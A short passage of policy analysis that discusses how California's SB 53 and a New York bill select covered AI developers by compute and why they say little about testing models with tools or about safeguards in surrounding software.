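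Compute is easy to measure, which helps explain why the laws use it to select which companies they cover. But this doesn't explain why the laws include so little about tools, since a law can use compute to select a developer and then require it to test its model with tools. Political compromise better explains that gap and the weak reporting rules.

Copying may still have had a subtler effect on SB 53, because the committee looked to what Google and OpenAI already published when it wanted to strengthen the bill. It might have added different requirements if it had started from an aircraft safety case. SB 53 also leaves safeguards in the software around the model largely to each company's framework, but lawmakers could have fixed this by adding tools and other software to the topics that every framework must cover. New York's legislature included them in its June 2025 bill, and they were removed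 only when the governor brought the law into line with California's.
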